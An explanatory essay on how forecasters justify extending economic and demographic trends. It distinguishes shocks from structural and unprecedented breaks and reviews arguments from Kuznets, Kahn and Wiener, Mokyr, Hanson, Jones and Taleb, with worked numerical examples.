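# Assuming no unprecedented break: how forecasters justify extending trends, and how they treat wars and other great shocks

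## What is a forecaster assuming when a trend is extended into the future?

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster measures how a quantity has changed in the past and assumes it will keep changing in the same way. Demographers do this with populations, economists with income and output, and engineers with the cost and power of machines. The method is easy to justify over a year or two, but over several decades it depends on the large assumption that nothing will permanently throw the quantity off its path. In the past few centuries, world wars, depressions and epidemics interrupted many trends, but similar events had happened before. A few other events, above all the Industrial Revolution, had no precedent. Long-range forecasts usually leave out both kinds of event, but for different reasons.

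If income per person in a country is $50,000 a year and has grown by about 2% a year for as long as records exist, extending that rate for thirty years gives about $90,600. The forecaster is assuming that 2% is the true rate; at 1.5%, the result would be about $78,200. Whatever produced the growth, such as new techniques, investment, schooling or a rising share of people at work, must continue or be replaced by other sources. Recessions and wars can still happen, since the years behind the 2% average included some, but they must be no more frequent or damaging than before, unless the country catches up afterwards. The forecaster also assumes that nothing unprecedented happens, good or bad. An invention that doubled everyone's output would make the projection as wrong as a nuclear war would. Finally, "income" must keep roughly the same meaning, which is a demanding assumption given thirty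 years of new products.

Forecasters seldom spell these conditions out. Together they make up the *continuity assumption*, which is that future changes will stay within the range of changes under which the trend held in the past. That range can include large shocks. If a trend survived two world wars, a forecaster has some reason to expect that it would survive a third of the same size, but no reason to expect that it would survive a war ten times as destructive.

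### Trends, shocks and breaks

A *trend* is the steady path, often a constant growth rate, that a forecaster fits to past data and extends. When a quantity x grows at a constant rate its logarithm rises in a straight line, so economists usually write

ln x(t) = a + g·t + e(t)

where a fixes the height of the line, g its steepness (about 0.0198 for growth of 2% a year), and e(t) is the gap between the line and the actual figure in year t. The table follows an index of income that starts at 100, grows 2% a year, and meets trouble in year 3.

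| Year | Trend | Shock, then recovery | Level shift | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 104.0 | 104.0 | 104.0 | 104.0 |
| 3 | 106.1 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 105.1 |
| 4 | 108.2 | 102.8 | 97.4 | 106.1 |
| 5 | 110.4 | 110.4 | 99.4 | 107.2 |
| 10 | 121.9 | 121.9 | 109.7 | 112.7 |
| 30 | 181.1 | 181.1 | 163.0 | 137.5 |

A *shock* is a sudden disturbance of a kind the record already contains, such as a war, a depression or a pandemic. Here it pushes income 10% below trend in year 3, and the country makes up the whole loss by year 5, so only e(t) has changed. A *structural break* is a lasting change in the trend itself. It may be a *level shift*, which changes a, so that income stays 10% below the old line permanently but grows as fast as before. Or it may be a *slope change*, which changes g, so that growth drops to 1% a year and stays there.

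In year 3 the shock and the level shift both leave income at 95.5, so nobody at that point could tell which path the country was on. The slope change is even harder to detect. In year 3 it leaves income only 1% below trend, well within the ordinary variation in the statistics, but by year 13 income is lower than on the level-shift path, and by year 30 it is 24% below trend. At these magnitudes, at least, losing a percentage point of annual growth affects a thirty-year forecast more than a dramatic shock does.

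An *unprecedented break* is a structural break whose kind of cause does not appear in the forecaster's data. Shocks can cause structural breaks too, as when a war leaves a country on a permanently lower trend line, but forecasters can use earlier wars to estimate how often wars happen and what they do. They have no past cases from which to estimate the frequency or typical damage of an unprecedented break.

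A projection calculates the figure that would follow if current rates continued, while a forecast asserts what will happen. Between them lies the *conditional forecast*, which holds only if a stated condition, such as "no major war", is met. Readers easily overlook the condition. At a meeting recorded in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), an issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the oceanographer Roger Revelle recalled that a federal planning commission had in 1935 put the American population of 1990 at 165 million. The man who organised the work had pointed out that the figure would hold only if the low birth rates of the 1930s continued. "Everybody bought his prediction," Revelle said, "paying no attention to the rider." By 1965 the country already had 190 million people, which disproved the forecast people had made from the projection but not the projection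 itself.

### The surprise-free projection

In the same issue of Daedalus, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a policy research organisation, made the best-known attempt to say exactly what forecasters do and do not claim when they make a long projection. They were writing about the world thirty-three years ahead for a commission chaired by the sociologist Daniel Bell. They began with a "multifold trend" of thirteen connected tendencies in Western society, including the accumulation of scientific knowledge, growing affluence, population growth and urbanisation. They traced most of these back hundreds of years and expected them to last at least until 2000. They then projected population, literacy, national product, energy and military strength, choosing at each point the extrapolation that grew continuously out of the present and fitted both the multifold trend and current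 expectations. They called the result the *surprise-free projection* and defined it as one that seems "less surprising than any other specific possibility".

A surprise-free projection may include a change in a trend's slope, provided that informed people already expect it. Kahn and Wiener compared this kind of projection with the economist's "naive" projection, in which current tendencies simply continue. A naive projection gave a world population of about 7.2 billion in 2000, while their surprise-free projection gave 6.4 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion.

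Kahn and Wiener's projection ruled out any major change in the older nations that might come from war, revolution, famine, pestilence, natural disaster, depression or stagnation. It also ruled out changes that might come from cheap "doomsday" weapons, new mass movements, or a China whose economy grew 10% a year. The list mixes shocks with unprecedented breaks. Pestilence and depression are shocks that have occurred many times, while a doomsday weapon would be an unprecedented break. The difference hardly mattered for Kahn and Wiener's purpose, since either would have surprised their readers, but it matters a great deal for judging how likely the projection is to fail.

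A path without disruptions can be "less surprising than any other" and still be unlikely. If twenty disruptive events each have a 10% chance of happening within the period, independently of one another, the chance that none of them happens is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12%. The chance that one named event happens and the other nineteen do not is about 1.4%. The undisturbed path is therefore nine times likelier than any path with a single named disruption, but it still has about an 88% chance of being wrong. Kahn and Wiener recognised this, writing that it would be very surprising if any thirty-three-year period failed to produce many political and technological surprises. They suggested that a sceptical reader might use the projection chiefly as a norm for comparison and disagreement.

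They had tried the exercise on the past. A surprise-free projection made in 1900 would have shown Western dominance, parliamentary government and general optimism. The next thirty-three years brought the First World War, the fall of five major dynasties, the rise of communism and fascism, and the Great Depression. The years after 1933 brought another world war, mass murder on an extraordinary scale, decolonisation and the Cold War. They judged that most of these events would not have been predicted by any individual or research group at the start of either period.

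From the surprise-free projection, Kahn and Wiener built a *standard world*, a coherent picture of the year 2000 that they presented as the least improbable of many alternatives. They set eight *canonical variations* around it. Two are more integrated than the standard world, with arms control and a good deal of consultation among governments, three are more inward-looking, and three are in greater disarray. Even in the worlds in greatest disarray, "no large central wars have occurred". American output per head was about $3,560 in 1965, and their range for 2000 ran from under $5,000 to more than $15,000, which implies annual growth of between a little under 1% and more than 4%. This range leaves ample room for error in the growth rate but makes no provision for a war on the scale of the two world wars.

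### Mutations and fatal discontinuities

Economists who write about breaks have borrowed the word "mutation" from biology. In *Creative Destruction*, a chapter of *Capitalism, Socialism, and Democracy*, Joseph Schumpeter (1950) wrote of a "process of industrial mutation" that continually remakes the economy from within, destroying the old structure as it creates a new one. His examples are the shifts from the charcoal furnace to the modern one, from the water wheel to the power plant, and from the mail-coach to the aeroplane. In an earlier book, quoted by the Dallas Fed (2001), he had written of "spontaneous and discontinuous changes" in industrial and commercial life. He thought wars and revolutions often shape industrial change but are not its main drivers.

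In Schumpeter's account, economic upheavals come in rushes separated by comparative quiet, and they never cease. A smooth trend of 2% growth a year may therefore be the sum of many upheavals, each violent within its own industry but occurring at different times. A forecaster who extends that trend assumes that upheavals will continue at about the usual rate and add up to about the usual total.

In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, distinguished small inventions from large ones. Nuvolari (2026), in *Innovation as economic history*, quotes the original definitions. *Microinventions* are "small, incremental steps that improve, adapt and streamline existing techniques", while a *macroinvention* starts from "a radical new idea, without a clear precedent". Microinventions come out of deliberate, cumulative work, which people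 do more of when it is profitable. Macroinventions depend much more on luck and respond only weakly to prices and incentives. For forecasting, this difference matters as much as the difference in size. As long as firms keep spending money on improvement, forecasters have a reason to expect small steps to continue, but they have no comparable reason to expect the next macroinvention in one decade rather than another.

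Clark (1993), in *Economic growth in history and in theory*, a review of Mokyr's book, found the distinction between the two types of mutation reasonable but the theory around it close to empty, because Mokyr had quantified nothing and so no possible history of invention could count against it. The complaint seems fair, and it applies to forecasting too. Unless someone sets a size threshold for macroinventions beforehand, historians can identify them only after seeing what they did. Mokyr has since noted limits to the biological comparison. Mokyr (2000), in *Natural History and Economic History*, pointed out that genetic mutations are random with respect to what an organism needs, whereas inventors search in some direction. Mokyr (2018) admitted to being wary of forcing economic history into a framework from another discipline.

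Mokyr (1998), in *Science, Technology, and Knowledge*, followed the economist Ulrich Witt in stressing that evolutionary change has no end state, because unforeseeable mutations can always upset the existing arrangement. In his 2000 lecture, Mokyr said that dinosaurs died out because their environment changed suddenly and violently, not because they were unfit, and he wondered whether human history has similar events. An unprecedented break could be a change in the thing that is evolving, like a mutation, or in its surroundings, like an asteroid strike.

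Vaclav Smil, a Canadian scholar of energy and the environment, instead distinguished changes by their speed. In *The Next 50 Years*, Smil (2005) used the term *fatal discontinuities* for sudden events that could change the prospects of civilisation: natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and giant eruptions, viral pandemics, and "transformational wars". A companion essay surveyed *unfolding trends*, the gradual demographic, economic, strategic and environmental changes that alter the world. Smil's 2008 book covered both.

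Most of Smil's discontinuities have happened before, so they are not unprecedented breaks. Martin Lewis notes in his review of the book, *Predicting the future* (Issues in Science and Technology), that Smil put the likelihood of an influenza pandemic within fifty years at close to 100%. Such a pandemic could be a catastrophe, but an event that a forecaster regards as nearly certain can hardly be without precedent. A slow trend, however, can carry a society into conditions that no society has known. Charles Perrow, who reviewed the book for American Scientist (2009), thought that the unfolding trends worried Smil more than the sudden disasters did. One example is Japan, which is on course to become the most aged of the rich societies and already has whole villages standing empty. Lewis also thought that Smil gave too little attention to "unknown unknowns", the events that nobody can yet imagine,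 though he granted that one book could hardly deal with every form of unpredictability. Any such catalogue has this limit, because forecasters can estimate the likelihood only of hazards they know about, such as asteroid impacts.

### Four events, and what counts as a precedent

Whether a shock has a precedent depends on how far back the data go and how narrowly the event is defined. The influenza of 1918 killed tens of millions of people within about two years. It had precedents in the long run, since epidemics are among the oldest recorded events. In England the population fell by almost half in the century after 1349 as the Black Death kept returning, and Clark notes that output per worker rose substantially because each survivor had more land and capital. But an American demographer working in 1917 from the national series of annual death statistics, which began in 1900, would have found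 no pandemic in it. The series would have included a precedent only if it went back to 1889, when an earlier influenza pandemic began. Even with that longer series, the 1918 influenza would be unprecedented if the event were defined as an influenza that killed healthy young adults in such numbers.

The crash of 1929 raises a different difficulty. Wall Street had seen panics before, including those of 1873 and 1907, so the crash itself was a shock. The depression that followed was also a familiar kind of event, but it cut American output by more than a quarter in four years, far more than any earlier slump in the country. By the definitions above it was not an unprecedented break, yet the continuity assumption failed because the fall was outside the range the trend had come through before. A forecaster could call the depression unprecedented by defining its kind as "a slump that cuts output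 by a quarter", but kinds defined that narrowly would make many other events unprecedented too.

An event can break some trends and leave others alone, so calling it a break tells the reader little unless the series is named. The atomic bomb is an example. The energy in a kilogram of explosive had risen slowly through centuries of chemistry, then jumped by a factor of thousands in 1945, through a physical process that no earlier weapon had used. In that series the bomb is a very clear case of an unprecedented break. The break is less clear if the series is the destruction of cities from the air, because American bombers had already burnt much of Tokyo with incendiaries that March. Kahn and Wiener's multifold trend includes an increasing capability for mass destruction among its thirteen tendencies, and the bomb continues that trend with one more step, though a very long one. It had barely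 any effect on the trend in American income per person.

The Industrial Revolution is the strongest case, because even a forecaster with a very long record would have missed it. Kahn and Wiener observed that until the last two or three centuries, no large society had produced more than the equivalent of $200 per person a year. Clark puts the start of rapid gains in efficiency at about 1770, after at least 10,000 years of very slow gains. A careful observer in 1750 would have projected more of the same. Extending the modern trend backwards also fails. If American output per person was $3,560 in 1965 and had always grown at 2% a year, it would have been $200 around 1820, $50 around 1750, and about $10 in the 1660s. The 1750 figure is the bottom of Kahn and Wiener's preindustrial range, and nobody could have lived on the 1660s figure, so the slope must have changed at some point. In *Long Term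 Growth and Technological Change*, Mokyr asked economists whether sustained growth is the normal state of an economy unless something blocks it, or whether the stationary state is normal and the past two hundred years are a change of regime. A forecaster who extends modern growth assumes an answer to this question, usually without noticing.

Whether even the Industrial Revolution was unprecedented depends on how broadly we define the kind of event it was. Mokyr (2020), in *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation?*, names the water mill and the printing press as earlier radical inventions, but argues that, until the Industrial Revolution, new techniques were too weak to speed up the economy's very slow growth by much. In 1750 there were therefore precedents for a burst of radical invention, but not for one that permanently raised the growth rate. Contemporaries would not have noticed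 the difference quickly. According to a passage on the writer Virginia Postrel's Dynamist Blog, few scholars now think that the Industrial Revolution raised growth abruptly; most of the gains in income came slowly and over long periods, much as in the last column of the table.

Mokyr (1997), in *Are We Living in the Middle of an Industrial Revolution?*, warned that historical analogies are more dangerous in technology than anywhere else, because technological change is unpredictable, cumulative and irreversible. A cumulative process never repeats itself exactly, so any new technology is unprecedented when described in enough detail, though it has many precedents if it counts simply as an invention. Before looking at the event in question, the forecaster therefore has to decide how far back the record should go and which events count as the same kind, and to define that kind in terms of the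 series being forecast. For example, a forecaster can count the events since 1870 that cut national output by a tenth within two years, but cannot count "upheavals like 1929", because that phrase does not specify which events qualify.

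## What reasons are given for assuming that nothing unprecedented will happen?

After choosing a series to extend, how far back to take its record and which events to include, forecasters still have to justify leaving out every other kind of event. They cannot do this by counting past cases, because an unprecedented event has none. Economists and futurists have offered five main arguments. Some are reasons to believe that no unprecedented break will occur, while others are only reasons to leave such breaks out of the central forecast, which a person could accept while thinking a break quite likely. Much bad long-range forecasting comes from mistaking a reason to leave breaks out for a reason not to expect them.

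### The tested range

Simon Kuznets, the economist who did most to create American national income statistics, gave the continuity assumption its classic form. Kuznets (1954), in *Concepts and Assumptions in Long-Term Projections of National Product*, pointed out that nobody can ask whether a statement about the future is true, only whether there are weighty grounds for accepting it. A projection therefore needs some order in the past and some link between the past and the future. Historians and statisticians can find the order. Nobody can observe the link, and Kuznets put it in negative terms: there is no evidence that coming changes will exceed the range of conditions within which the order held. Written out, the argument runs:

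1. The trend held while the conditions that affect it varied widely.
2. Nothing visible today suggests that those conditions will soon vary more widely than that.
3. Therefore the trend will probably continue.

The first premise explains why a trend measured over an eventful period is better evidence than one measured over a quiet period. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) puts American growth at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. That period includes two world wars, the Great Depression, the move of most workers from farms to factories and then to offices, and the arrival of electricity and computers. A forecaster who measured growth only between 1992 and 2007 might get nearly the same figure, but the country had nothing worse than one mild recession in those years, so the figure is weak evidence that the trend can withstand larger shocks.

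The weak point is the step from having no evidence of a break to expecting none. Kuznets called it a "jump" and an "act of faith". A lack of warning signs is reassuring only to the extent that a coming break would produce signs people could recognise. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% chance of a break. If nine breaks in ten give recognisable signs beforehand, and such signs never appear otherwise, seeing none lowers the chance to about 1%. If only one break in ten gives signs, the chance falls only to about 9%. Unprecedented breaks are probably closer to the second case, since nobody has seen what comes before one.

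The forecaster also has to know which conditions matter. A chemist heating a gas in a sealed vessel knows what to hold constant, but Kuznets thought economists had no comparable theory of growth. If growth depended only on technology and the number of workers, a forecaster could ignore revolutions, changes in institutions and the exhaustion of resources. Without such a theory, any of these might matter, and a forecaster who compares past changes with coming ones can reach only what Kuznets called "a rough judgment". Economists have better models of growth now than they had in 1954, but they still can't use them to determine which conditions are safe to ignore.

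Kuznets replied that the alternatives are worse. A forecaster who rejects the assumption can either say nothing about the future or fall back on prophecy and hunches. This shows that anyone who wants to forecast from evidence has to make the assumption, but not that it is likely to be true. The argument is still useful in practice because it lets forecasters drop the assumption once somebody can point to a coming change outside the tested range. When Kuznets wrote, he thought that lasting full employment and a long cold war might be such changes. Full employment had occurred before only in brief phases of the business cycle, and a long cold war resembled neither peace nor the short all-out wars in the record. He wanted forecasters to look for the nearest analogue to each and accept a wide margin of error. He also thought the assumption became less reliable the further ahead a forecast looked.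 A demographer can look about twenty years ahead because most of the future parents are already alive, but nobody can observe the generations that will determine the population 2,000 years from now.

### False alarms

Kuznets based a second argument on people's tendency to overrate how unusual their own times are. Some Americans thought an era was ending when the land frontier closed, when companies began to merge into giant trusts, when Congress introduced the income tax, and when it ended free immigration. Yet certain basic patterns in the growth of national product persisted through all four changes. Since those people were wrong, the argument goes, the next such claim is probably wrong too, and a forecaster should keep to the trend unless the evidence of extraordinary change is overpowering. Kuznets called this "a sound instinct, if only an instinct".

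In a Hudson Institute essay, Herman Kahn gave a reason to expect experts in particular to underestimate what is coming. They know the obstacles in their field thoroughly but cannot know the innovations that will overcome them, because if they knew a better way to do something, they would already be using it. Kahn therefore recommended simple extrapolation that includes the usual rate of innovation. He said it was a matter of record that journalists had often used this method to out-predict very skilled scientists, but he gave no count.

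The biologist Paul Ehrlich is a standard example of a forecaster who wrongly predicted a break. *Generalizing from One Trend*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recounts that in 1968 he forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and that he later said he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. Food production rose along with population, and death rates fell. But Ehrlich was also extrapolating. He extended the growth of population and assumed that food output could not keep up, so he predicted a break in one trend because he expected another to continue. Forecasters cannot simply follow a rule of sticking to the trend when two trends cannot both continue.

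Kuznets drew up his list knowing that the economy had kept growing, but its growth rate had varied a lot. In his nine-year averages, which smooth out business cycles, American output grew 91% per decade between 1873 and 1883, 37% from then until 1892, 53% until 1905, 31% until 1911 and 39% until 1926. Over forty years, output would multiply by about 2.9 at the slowest of these rates and by about 13 at the fastest. Officials declared the frontier closed after the 1890 census. Anyone who said then that an era of growth had ended was not obviously wrong, whether or not free land had anything to do with the slowdown.

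A warning that people act on also looks like a false alarm afterwards. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting Breaks and Forecasting During Breaks*, compare it to having a car's brakes repaired shortly before an emergency stop, after which the driver does not complain to the garage that no accident happened.

Nobody raised an alarm about some breaks, such as the slow rise in growth during the Industrial Revolution. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, has complained of false reassurance. In *The Fourth Quadrant* (2008), he recalls that Ben Bernanke, soon to be chairman of the Federal Reserve, spoke in 2004 of a new moderation in economic life while the banks were taking on the risks that nearly destroyed them. Four false alarms in a row are also weak evidence. If one alarm in five were genuine, a run of four false ones would still happen about 41%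 of the time.

People in most periods have felt that their own time was extraordinary, so the feeling is poor evidence that a trend will break. A specific account of how it will break should still be judged on its merits. Jones, for example, allows that artificial intelligence may be simply the latest general-purpose technology, after electricity, semiconductors and the internet, in which case it would continue the economic transformation of the past century. He also thinks a case can be made that "this time is different", because machines that automate intelligence could eventually do every task a person can. Past false alarms are a reason to ask for the details of that case, but they do not refute it.

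### Smooth totals

Many long-range forecasts concern totals such as national output, and totals often behave better than their parts. The argument from aggregation is:

1. An economy's progress is the sum of a very large number of separate advances.
2. Each advance is small beside the total, and the advances arrive independently of one another.
3. Independent ups and downs mostly cancel out when they are added together.
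4. Therefore the total will stay close to its trend even while particular industries depart sharply from theirs.

The economist Robin Hanson, who writes the blog Overcoming Bias, has recently defended the assumption that nothing unprecedented will happen. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?* he cites a large literature which finds that most of the value of innovation usually lies in many small improvements. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* he adds that even the rare big innovations move the overall curve only slightly.

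If an economy consists of N firms of equal size, and the yearly growth of each typically strays from its average by σ, then the growth of the total typically strays by σ/√N, provided that the firms are independent. *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) applies this formula to a million firms with a σ of 12%, so the growth of total output should stray by 12% divided by 1,000, or 0.012% a year. The real figure is about 1%, some eighty times as much, so either the firms move together or some of them are too large for their ups and downs to cancel out.

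Gabaix argued that shocks to individual firms fail to cancel out largely because some firms are so big. The hundred largest American firms have sales equal to about 29% of national output, and their individual ups and downs appear to account for a third of the variation in its growth. In 2000 Nokia alone contributed 1.6 percentage points to Finland's growth. This weakens the case for assuming no break less than it may seem to, because yearly fluctuations are not breaks in the trend. If the trend raised output by 81% over thirty years, and growth strayed from it by one percentage point each year, independently of the year before, output would typically end up only 5% or 6% off the trend, even if the economy never made up the difference.

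Adding up many firms protects a forecast against surprises that hit them separately, but gives it almost no protection against surprises that hit them together. If the growth rates of every pair of firms had a correlation of only 0.01, the total would stray by about 1.2% a year, and adding more firms would not reduce that figure. A world war or an epidemic affects nearly every industry at once, and so would many of the unprecedented events that people worry about.

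Kuznets had noticed long before that totals change more smoothly than their parts, and he admitted that he could not explain why. The population of the United States follows a steadier path than that of a single state, since people can move between states far more easily than into the country. National output is also steadier than the output of one industry. He looked for the cause in habits and institutions that act on society as a whole, and not in random fluctuations cancelling out, because he thought those were among the least important changes in the parts. As people grow richer, for example, they spend a smaller share of their income on food, and free societies seem to save only up to a fairly low share of theirs. He warned that even these patterns might not have held in ancient Rome or Egypt.

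Kuznets also saw that a steady total is harder to reason about than one of its parts. If people eat 2 pounds of prunes a year, and have eaten between 1.5 and 2.5 pounds for fifty years, a forecast of 10 pounds looks suspect because everybody knows what prunes are. Nobody has a comparable sense of the ceiling on total output per worker. Kuznets added that even prune consumption might reach 100 pounds if somebody discovered that prunes contained the elixir of youth.

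Hanson himself raises the most serious objection. Ordinary innovation is smooth, he writes, but *meta-innovation*, meaning improvement in the ways people try new things and spread the better ones, is very lumpy. A new loom is one advance, whereas a better way of producing inventions raises the rate at which all advances arrive, and so changes the slope of their total. The Industrial Revolution looks like an example. A note about AI progress on Issa Rice's wiki describes another possibility, in which many small improvements have little effect until they cross a threshold, as when a machine gets the one gear it lacked. The total can then jump even though every advance was small.

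A better defence of smooth totals than cancelling is that the steps of a job that have not been automated limit the gains from automating the others. Suppose a job has a hundred steps, each of which takes an hour. A machine that makes one step instantaneous cuts the job to ninety-nine hours, so output rises by about 1%. With fifty steps automated, output doubles, and with ninety it is ten times as high. Jones calls the remaining steps "weak links", and expects them to delay any acceleration of growth from AI until machines have taken over the vast majority of them. He points out that people today have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as people had in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) develops the idea into a model of how weak links restrain a growth explosion. *Growth Effects of AI Modest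 for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post summarising Jones's essay, takes its title from the same reasoning.

Weak links explain how a total can stay on trend while one of its parts departs sharply from its own. But in the hundred-step job, going from ninety automated steps to ninety-nine multiplies output by ten again. We would therefore see a long period of steady growth whether or not an acceleration was coming. Anyone who relies on this defence has to estimate how many weak links are left, and can't work that out from the past growth rate.

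### Breaks that nobody can foresee

Some forecasters accept that unprecedented breaks will happen but leave them out because they don't know if or when a break will come during the forecast period, or whether it would push the series up or down. Without that information, they have no reason to move the central forecast either way, so the trend remains the best single guess.

Castle and colleagues set out what forecasting a break would require. The break must be predictable in principle, and relevant information must exist and reach the forecaster in time. The forecaster also needs a model that uses this information, a way of choosing the right model, and forecasts accurate enough to be useful. Before the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, nobody had information that would have predicted the undersea earthquake. Instruments like those in the Pacific could have given warning of the wave after the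 earthquake, but the Indian Ocean had none. Economic breaks are even harder to forecast. Castle and colleagues expected very wide errors about whether a break would occur, when, in which direction and how large it would be, and they had no clear-cut example of anyone forecasting an economic break beforehand.

Whether an event is unforeseeable, though, depends on who is trying to foresee it. Castle and colleagues imagine a Maori looking out to sea in October 1769 who could not have predicted Captain Cook's arrival and had no words for much of what was on his ship. An observer on the Moon with a good telescope could have seen the *Endeavour* coming. Forecasters who assume no break because they cannot foresee one should therefore first check that nobody else is better placed to do so.

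Some statistical work supports extending trends. Granger and Jeon (2007), in *Long-term forecasting and evaluation*, expected simple trend curves to dominate forecasts thirty years ahead, even though they regarded breaks at unknown dates as certain. Pesaran and Timmermann (2005), in *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*, proved that when a model predicts a series from its own recent values, breaks leave its forecasts right on average as long as the long-run average of the series does not change. This condition is very restrictive for long-range forecasting, because a change in a trend's slope changes its average growth.

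The strong objection to publishing only a trend line is that a possible break widens the range of outcomes even where it doesn't change the central forecast, so the line alone leaves out most of what matters. Allowing for breaks can also improve the forecasts. In *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004) built a model of American Treasury bill rates that allowed for new breaks during the forecast period, with sizes and durations learned from earlier ones. It forecast better than methods that ignored breaks, particularly at long horizons. But the model relied on earlier breaks, and an unprecedented break has no earlier examples to learn from.

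Not knowing which direction a break would take does not always justify leaving the central forecast unchanged. Some possible breaks, such as a nuclear war, have no equally sudden opposite. Even balanced uncertainty about growth raises the average forecast. An index that starts at 100 reaches 181 after thirty years of 2% growth. If growth is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, the index will reach 135 or 243, which average 189. The middle growth rate is still 2%, but somebody budgeting for the average outcome would be wrong to use 181.

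Forecasters can allow for uncertainty by keeping the trend as the middle of the forecast and publishing a range around it. Lunsford and West (2021), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested such ranges on long annual records from many countries, at horizons of up to fifty years. For growth in output per person, several simple models gave ranges that were meant to contain 68% of outcomes and did contain about that share in the typical country. A later version (Lunsford and West, 2024) found the ranges reasonably well calibrated ten and twenty-five years ahead for series that tend to return to a stable average. This is good evidence that past variation gives a fair idea of ordinary uncertainty, including the kinds of shock in the records. The test could not show whether the ranges are wide enough for events that no country in the sample had experienced.

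### What plans are for

The last argument concerns what a projection is meant to do. Governments and firms make projections in order to choose between actions. If a catastrophe would make all the actions equally futile, its possibility cannot affect the choice, so planners may as well assume that it will not happen. The reasoning is valid and has an exact form. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe, and let an action a be worth B(a) if it happens and N(a) if it does not. The expected value of the action is

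p·B(a) + (1 − p)·N(a)

If B(a) is the same for every action, the ranking of actions depends only on N(a), and the probability p does not affect it, even if p is large. A planner could therefore think a catastrophe likely and still plan entirely for the world without one.

Kuznets also defended projections as useful, though in more general terms. He argued that people who act today already rely on some view of the future, and that "even inaction implies some picture of the future", so they should state their view openly. He wanted forecasters to begin each projection by naming the decisions it was meant to serve. He thought a forecaster who added "assuming no war" still had to judge how likely war was.

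B(a), the value of an action if the break happens, is hardly ever the same for every action. Suppose a town can build either a grain store, worth 10 in ordinary times and 500 in a famine, or a concert hall, worth 30 in ordinary times and nothing in a famine. A planner who assumes no famine builds the hall, but with a 5% chance of famine the store has the higher expected value, 34.5 against 28.5. Gerhard Colm of the National Planning Association made this point in his published comment on Kuznets. He observed that people carry an umbrella when showers are merely possible, not only when rain is the most likely weather. He suggested that a government planning against inflation during a defence build-up should prepare for international tension to get worse, because relaxing its measures later would be easier than tightening them.

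The argument also fails for any action that changes p, such as a treaty or a system of disease surveillance, because p then no longer drops out. And it covers only disasters, though a sudden doubling of everyone's income would also matter a great deal to decisions about pensions, debt and schooling.

Colm proposed separating the forecaster's job from the planner's. The forecaster should work out each reasonably likely case without favouring the safe one, and the planner should then decide whether to take precautions. On this view, a no-break projection is perfectly acceptable as one of several.

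### Induction and the turkey

All of these arguments except the one about the purpose of plans treat the past as a guide to the future, and in 1739 David Hume asked what could justify doing so. *The Problem of Induction*, Henderson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents Hume's argument as a dilemma. Inferring the next case from earlier ones assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic alone cannot prove this, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either, because any argument from experience already assumes it. Hume concluded that people extend the past into the future out of custom, and he did not suggest that they should stop.

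Some philosophers' replies to Hume closely resemble Kuznets's arguments. P. F. Strawson held that being reasonable simply means proportioning belief to the evidence, and that evidence grows stronger with the number of favourable cases and the variety of circumstances in which they are found. This is almost identical to the tested-range argument. Critics answer that following the usual standards does not show that the conclusion is likely to be true. Hans Reichenbach compared induction to an operation that may not save the patient but is the only thing that could, because induction will eventually find stable frequencies in the world if any method can. Kuznets similarly defended his assumption as the only one open to anybody who forecasts from evidence. But Reichenbach's guarantee holds only in the very long run, so it does not cover a thirty-year forecast. Others, including John Norton and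 Samir Okasha, deny that all inductions share a single presupposition and hold that each rests on particular facts about its subject. If they are right, a forecaster has to defend each trend separately by explaining what produces it.

Hume's problem doesn't count against no-break forecasts in particular, because any reason to expect a break also comes from experience. Taleb's turkey example is a more specific objection to them. A farmer feeds a turkey every day for 1,000 days, and each meal adds to its statistical evidence that humans care about its welfare. On day 1,001 the farmer kills it. Bertrand Russell told a similar story about a chicken in 1912.

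Kuznets would have considered the turkey's data weak, because its 1,000 observations all come from nearly the same circumstances and so test the trend over only a narrow range. A more serious problem is that the turkey does not know why the farmer feeds it. Kahn advised forecasters to examine the mechanisms behind the figures they extend, and here the mechanism that produces the trend also ends it, since every meal brings the turkey closer to its selling weight. Taleb describes a friend who bought a package of subprime loans because thirty years of history were said to prove the trade safe. That good record also helped to end itself, because it encouraged lenders to make worse loans.

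In such cases, Taleb requires evidence of safety, not just a lack of evidence of danger, much as people refuse water that might be poisonous without waiting for proof. Kuznets instead kept the trend until evidence appeared against it. The two rules conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different decisions. Taleb separates decisions that depend only on whether a statement is true from those that also depend on how much is at stake. A turkey that forecast breakfast every morning would have been right 1,000 times out of 1,001. That is an excellent forecasting record but a terrible reason to stay on the farm, because the one error was fatal.

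### Records that survivors keep

The turkey's record also has a defect that more data would not fix. While the turkey is alive to examine the record, it cannot include the turkey's own death. Taleb makes the same point about rare disasters in general, noting that most samples will not include them and that their victims cannot discuss them. If the farmer killed turkeys at random, with a chance of one in a thousand each day, a bird would have about a 37% chance of living through 1,000 days. If the chance were one in a million, it would almost certainly live. In both cases, any bird that survived would see the same record of 1,000 days without being killed.

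Opinions differ on how much a survivor can learn from its own survival. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a man who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and survives. The man could not have observed his own death, but he has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. By the same reasoning, a turkey that has lived 1,000 days can rule out a daily risk of death of one in ten. But its survival does little to distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million, and small risks are the ones that matter for long-range forecasts.

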